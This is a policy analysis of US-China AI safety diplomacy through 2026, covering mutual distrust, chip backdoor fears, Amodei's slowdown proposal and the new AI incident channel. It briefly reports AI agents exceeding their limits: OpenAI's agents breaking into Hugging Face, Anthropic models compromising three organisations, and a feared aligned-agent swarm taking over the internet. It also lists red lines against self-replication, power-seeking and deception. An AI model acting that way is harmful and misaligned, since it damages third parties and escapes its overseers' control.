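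### Why offers to reduce risk can look like traps

Secrecy also affects how China judges the United States. Zhao said that Chinese experts tend to assume the worst about how far the American military has taken AI and autonomous weapons. Satellite images cannot settle the question because they do not show a drone's software. Analysts also have an incentive to overestimate secret American systems, since underestimating one may leave the country exposed and overestimating one is unlikely to get them into trouble. American analysts face similar incentives, but their debate is more open, so others can challenge them.

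Zhao also thinks that Beijing rejects many efforts to manage risk because it fears they would make American provocation safer. In a hypothetical example, American and Chinese forces have two dangerous encounters a year, each with a 1% chance of starting a war, so the annual risk is about 2%. A reliable hotline might cut the chance to 0.5% per encounter. If the United States then felt safe enough to cause five encounters a year, the annual risk would rise to about 2.5%.

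A Chinese strategist who reasons this way will see the danger of escalation as protection against the United States. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. American officials saw this as reckless. Chinese officials may have thought that taking the call would show the Pentagon it could act first and ease tensions later.

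The reasoning only works if hotlines encourage the United States to take more risks, and there is little public evidence that they do. American ships and aircraft already operate near China without a hotline they can rely on. Misunderstanding is also only part of the explanation. According to Zhao, many Chinese experts accept crisis management, but political leaders are more willing to use danger deliberately as leverage. Better explanations from American diplomats would not make those leaders less willing to do so.

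AI could make such suspicion more dangerous. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that a technical failure may look like a deliberate attack and that fast-moving systems leave governments little time to tell the difference. The July break-in shows how this could happen, because OpenAI took about a week to notice it. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, investigators in Beijing might have traced the attack to American computers before anyone at OpenAI could explain it.

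### American chips

Beijing worries both that Washington will cut off its supply of advanced chips and that Washington will keep selling them. The first worry is easy to understand, since American export controls already do this. Zhao said in 2023 that Washington had never made clear what China could do to avoid tighter controls, and that it had failed to separate limits on China's military from limits on its economy, so the controls looked like an attempt to hold back the whole country.

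Beijing's fear of continued sales of US chips became public in July 2025. Soon after the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, the Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors", hidden features that could let someone track a chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

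No public evidence shows that the H20 contained a backdoor, but the suspicion had some basis because members of Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to be able to report their location. Such a chip would not necessarily have an off switch, though engineers in Beijing could reasonably ask what else a future law might require.

American officials had also given China a reason to fear dependence. That month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), says each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it.

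Fear of sabotage through foreign chips and fear of a sudden loss of supply both lead China to build its own chips. This makes the motive behind its security warnings hard to judge. Discouraging Chinese companies from buying better foreign chips puts them at a disadvantage, which suggests that the concern is sincere, but it also guarantees customers for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. No independent estimate exists of how likely sabotage is, so nobody can say whether China gives it too much weight. The risk of a sudden loss of supply is much better documented.

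### The slowdown call of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the development of AI for two reasons (Amodei, 2026). He said AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet by infecting huge numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

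He proposed that each leading company first give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop smuggling and the use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He wrote that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, and that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation.

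The Chinese government responded within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. The state-run Global Times described it as a "Cold War playbook". Stan observes that the Commerce Ministry treated one executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy.

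The most substantial criticism was that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this contradictory in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026). Lee asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power.

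Amodei's position is consistent if a larger American lead makes it safe for American companies to slow down. But it offers China little, because China would have to accept limits on its own progress while the American lead grew during the years Amodei considers most important for world politics. A government that already sees risk reduction as a trap would find strong support for that view in his position.

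Chinese critics also suspected a commercial motive. In the same People's Daily article, Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its value. Xiao Qian argued that Anthropic wanted protection from cheap Chinese open models. Some American investors made similar accusations. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

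Amodei's essay partly supports this reading. He writes that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain from it, and Guo's reply did not address the evidence about faster progress or the July incident.

Chinese officials apparently do not reject that evidence. On 14 September, the day Guo spoke, TC260 published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which warned of the same two developments that Amodei did. Guo may have meant the warnings about China, not those about AI. Either way, Beijing disagreed with the essay mostly about who should stay ahead, and less about whether the danger is real.

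Later events probably strengthened Chinese suspicions. In November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, one of the steps Amodei had asked for. The US government also had its own reasons to act after the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips. The same month, Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the United States should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

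### How Chinese technologists heard the warning

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that political analysts in Beijing tend to explain American warnings by looking at company accounts and opinion polls. Zhang thinks this method is sound but misses how sincerely many Americans hold their beliefs and how much they disagree with each other. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang told a well-informed Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he expects AI to bring enormous power. The attendee found it almost implausible that this was his whole reason.

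Engineers have reacted with more anger. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that spread widely. Liu feared a future in which a few technology companies control the best AI, and compared Anthropic's permanent control of it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Commenters overwhelmingly agreed. They are not a representative sample of Chinese engineers, but several large Chinese media outlets also covered the post sympathetically.

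Liu's main worry, shared by many Western researchers, is concentration of power. He described the alternative, a society in which everyone benefits from AI, as communism, then broke off because he was worried about the censors. A Chinese engineer can freely accuse an American company of concentrating power, but can hardly accuse the Chinese state of it. Censorship and distrust of the United States thus both push the debate toward the power of American companies.

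Liu also said that he expected AI to match his own skills within a year, but that he kept working on it because other companies would continue if he stopped. American developers often give the same reason.

### Chinese scholars who want safety cooperation

Despite this distrust, some in China publicly support working with the United States. In September 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang and the policy scholar Xue Lan signed an international call on governments to create institutions for AI emergencies. Three days after Amodei's essay, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence forum in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing, ABC News reported.

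Xiao Qian argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse most need attention, because small groups could soon do what only advanced state laboratories once could. Xiao also warns that "excessive securitisation" of technology deepens mistrust, and that governments will find it hard to cooperate on safety if they see every advance as a rival's gain.

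Because trust is so low, Xiao recommends starting small. The two countries could agree on what basic terms mean, compare how they test models, rehearse responding to an AI failure together and set up a way to communicate when nobody knows who caused an incident. These steps suit the problem Zhao described because none requires either side to reveal a secret weapon or give up a lead. Agreeing on terms would also help clarify words such as *anquan*.

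In September, though, Xiao was among the critics who accused Amodei of protecting his company. Scholars can want cooperation on safety and still distrust an American proposal for it, so American officials should not assume that every Chinese critic of one dismisses the risks. In the essays, Xiao also asks Washington to change its mindset but does not name Chinese secrecy as an obstacle.

It is hard to know how much such scholars influence policy. Their support for dialogue is safe to express because it matches the government's public position. Zhao said in 2023 that leaders increasingly left Chinese experts out of internal policy discussions, but he still saw talks with these experts as the best available way to reach the leaders. If he is right, American experts may persuade their Chinese colleagues that a risk is real long before anyone in Beijing with the power to act is convinced.

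## Which risks the two governments have agreed to discuss

Officials, unlike scholars, have to decide which subjects they can safely raise with a rival. Between 2024 and 2026, American and Chinese officials settled on a short list: serious incidents involving AI models, tests before release, and human control over nuclear weapons and perhaps over other large military operations.

### From Geneva to Beijing

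Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round. The only concrete result of that period was the promise on nuclear weapons that the two presidents made in Lima six months later.

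Talks resumed under Trump, who visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). A Chinese assessment, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), credits the visit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. Four months after the visit, the two sides had signed nothing, as Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

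Before the next summit, Chinese state media and commentators reversed Bessent's explanation, saying Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the advantage (Asia Times, 2026). Both explanations make the talks easier to defend at home, but they also give each government a reason to lose interest if it decides the balance has shifted.

### The channel for AI incidents

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September 2026. According to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), he told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". China's state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI". China's commerce ministry later called the talks the countries' first dialogue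 on AI, but Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) shows that they were only the first under Trump.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published lists of results that are nearly identical on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) mentions a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese text uses "AI". Trump uses the phrase for all artificial intelligence, while most researchers reserve it for systems far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House claim that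 the two leaders agreed on the new term, but Chinese officials have kept using "AI" when stating their own position. If the two governments write rules for the channel, they will have to specify which systems the rules cover.

According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology, and set up the direct channel for serious incidents. Xinhua's report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), omits all three subjects and mentions only shared risks and misunderstandings.

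A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting.

The missing threshold matters most. After the Soviet Union delayed telling its neighbours about the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed in 1986 to notify one another of nuclear accidents. That convention, which binds both China and the United States, applies when radioactive material crosses or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. AI has no measure comparable to a radiation reading, and it is hard to say whether July's break-in at Hugging Face, in which one American company's agents attacked another American company, would have required notification under a similar rule.

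### What "minimum guardrails" meant in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they both thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what that meant. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and no official text seems to contain the phrase. In Xinhua's Chinese-language summary, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's *anquan* risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump proposes cooperation on farm goods, energy and superintelligence. The summary mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. The phrase therefore probably describes a friendly exchange between the two presidents, and there is no evidence that they agreed on specific rules.

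The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 promise, which covers only nuclear weapons. But the claim rests on one American official's account, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

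Even if Xi agreed to exactly those words, they would not cover most of what armed forces do with AI. A general's order to invade would count as human involvement in a major operation, even if every drone in the invasion could choose its own targets. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons is also narrow. Its 2022 paper for United Nations talks described them as weapons that, among other things, work without any human control from start to finish and cannot be stopped once launched, so a weapon with an off switch would arguably fall outside the definition.

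### Global rules and a private line

Trump's public statements in September seemed to contradict Treasury Secretary Bessent's diplomacy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that on 22 September, two days after Bessent announced the notification proposal, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

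In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy are not fully consistent, but they are easier to reconcile than they look. A president who dislikes regulation can accept a notification channel because it doesn't limit what American companies may build and involves one foreign government instead of a world body. Xi's phrase commits China to nothing that anyone could check, but it helps Beijing look like the responsible party, especially among the 29 countries in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July.

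Company leaders asked for more than either government has accepted. On 23 September, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that countries begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and finally a global alert system. Altman also called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Bessent's proposal resembles Amodei's alert system, but it covers only two countries and doesn't include verification.

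### What the chosen subjects have in common

The table shows how far the two governments have gone on several subjects, and whether either would lose an advantage by cooperating. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Subject | Position at the end of November 2026 | Cost of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents involving AI models | Channel agreed, without a published procedure | Low, though an alert may reveal a weakness |
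| Tests before release | Americans expect an exchange of best practices | Low, if each side chooses what to share |
| AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint promise in 2024 | Almost none |
| AI in other major military operations | Human involvement agreed, according to Bessent | Depends on what "major" means |
| Advanced chips | Outside the AI talks | High for Washington |
| State surveillance | Absent from the published results | High for Beijing, and some for Washington |
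| The pace of AI development | Absent from the published results, and Trump opposes a slowdown | High for both |

Both countries are exposed to the risks near the top of the table. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists incidents from last summer involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic, for instance, found that its models had compromised three other organisations in July. Officials in either country can therefore describe an incident channel as protection from the other country's models.

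A government that reports an incident can also blame a company's mistake, criminals who stole a model or an agent that did something nobody intended. That is much easier than admitting to a fault in its own weapons or laboratories. AI-assisted terrorism is similarly easy to discuss because the blame falls on others, and Edelman told Brookings that the two sides in unofficial talks also shared a concern about cyberattacks. Yet neither the Chinese list from September nor Bessent's three subjects in November names biological weapons or criminal hackers. Both countries have already renounced biological weapons, so a joint statement against AI-assisted bioterrorism would require almost no concession from either. Its absence suggests that the agenda is still quite undeveloped.

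Siddiqui and colleagues found that US and Chinese documents agree most on unreliable performance and on telling users enough about a system. These are mostly matters for each country's own regulators, so the two governments do not seem to have chosen topics for discussion based on similar language in their documents.

### What stays off the table

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept chip controls out of the September AI talks. Roytburg, however, describes looser controls as one of Xi's main requests for the visit. Washington tightened the controls on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the two leaders left unresolved.

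Two Chinese ministries have also proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to their country's export-control list, partly because the technology might escape control or spread improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Both governments cite safety as a reason to restrict exports, and each decides alone what safety requires. On the Chinese side, TC260 lists a sudden loss of chips as an AI risk in itself. An agenda of "shared" risks leaves it out because the United States is the source of that risk.

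Surveillance is missing from the agreed topics for a different reason. If American diplomats asked China to limit police use of facial recognition, Chinese diplomats would ask about US intelligence agencies, and Chinese leaders see such systems as part of keeping power. Jobs and children's safety are also missing, but that means little because each country can protect its own workers and teenagers without the other's help.

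### What unofficial experts propose

Much of the groundwork comes from Track II dialogue, in which experts from the two countries meet unofficially. In 2024, participants in one such dialogue, run by Brookings and Tsinghua University, published a shared glossary of AI terms. Xiao Qian still recommends this kind of first step.

Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has been more ambitious. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, proposed a set of red lines. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out highly damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. The scientists wanted governments to require developers to show that their models would stay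 within these lines.

The official agenda includes the tests and alerts that such a system would need, but no thresholds. Testers in Beijing and Washington could compare their procedures for years without agreeing on which results should stop a release.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before an emergency. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, which is developing a crisis communication system, so they have some stake in the idea. It is still sensible, because an official is more likely to believe a strange warning from someone they have met.

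Bessent and He now handle the AI talks as well as trade. They have regular access to the two leaders, which the diplomats in Geneva lacked. But this arrangement also ties the AI talks to a trade truce that was due to expire in January 2027. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan could still end the AI talks before they produce anything. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

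### Whether anyone would pick up the phone

At the 2023 panel, Drexel called agreements between the two countries overhyped and noted that existing hotlines go unanswered. There is good evidence for the second point. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's top adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used a hotline to Beijing, it had rung for hours in an empty room. China also cut off several military channels in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and restored them only after Biden and Xi met more than a year later. The September 2026 list includes a promise that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which suggests that the existing lines don't work well.

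The closest precedent for the AI channel gives Drexel's first point some support. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline. Break-ins by Chinese groups fell, but the security company FireEye found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, a year before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

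An AI alert differs from a military call, though. During a military crisis, Chinese leaders may gain leverage by staying silent. If a foreign AI agent is inside a Chinese bank, they have every reason to answer. The harder part is getting the other government to call. For an alert to help, four things have to happen:

chance that the channel helps = chance that someone notices in time × chance that the government reports it × chance that the other side answers × chance that it believes the report

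Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers notice half of all serious incidents in time, governments report half of those, and officials answer 80% of the calls and believe half of what they hear. The channel then helps in 10% of serious incidents. Answering every call would raise that figure only to 12.5%, while reporting every incident that developers noticed would double it to 20%.

Either government may not learn of an incident in time to warn the other. OpenAI was slow to notice the July break-in, and the United States seems to have no general federal law that would have required the company to tell Washington. China sets strict reporting deadlines, but a manager can still hide an incident, and Beijing may not want to tell a rival about those it does discover. A duty to notify does not guarantee honest reporting either. International health rules already required China to report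 dangerous outbreaks when COVID-19 appeared.

Drexel's scepticism is therefore a good reason to give the announcements little credit until procedures exist, but a weaker reason to oppose the channel. The channel needs few resources and could matter a great deal in the one case where a runaway agent looks like a deliberate attack. The German Marshall Fund similarly describes recent US-China engagement as mostly frustrating, but thinks that low expectations "should not mean no expectations".

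### Size or convenience

The largest risk does not always belong at the top of a diplomatic agenda, because cooperation reduces some risks more than others. Suppose one hazard will kill 1,000 people and talks could prevent 1% of those deaths, while another will kill 100 and talks could prevent 30%. Talks would save 10 lives if they dealt with the first hazard and 30 if they dealt with the second. A fair assessment of the agenda therefore depends on both the size of each risk and how much of it the two countries can reduce only by working together.

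Incidents involving advanced models meet this test well, so the two governments have chosen at least one serious subject. Such incidents can cross borders within minutes, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked dangerous capabilities and AI-assisted attacks highest.

The best evidence that the two governments chose their agenda for convenience is that it omits competitive pressure, which the same experts also rated among the most severe risks. Each government could restrain competition between its own companies, but neither can end a race between countries alone, so they have an obvious reason to discuss it. They left it out because any remedy would require Washington, Beijing or both to slow down somewhat. Laboratory accidents may also have been omitted for convenience, given the quarrel over COVID-19, but no public estimate shows how they compare with the risks on the agenda.

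So far, each government has promised to talk about AI, to give warnings and to keep a human involved in the decision. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing on a definition of a serious incident would be a modest result, but it would give outsiders their first way to tell whether either government was keeping its promises.
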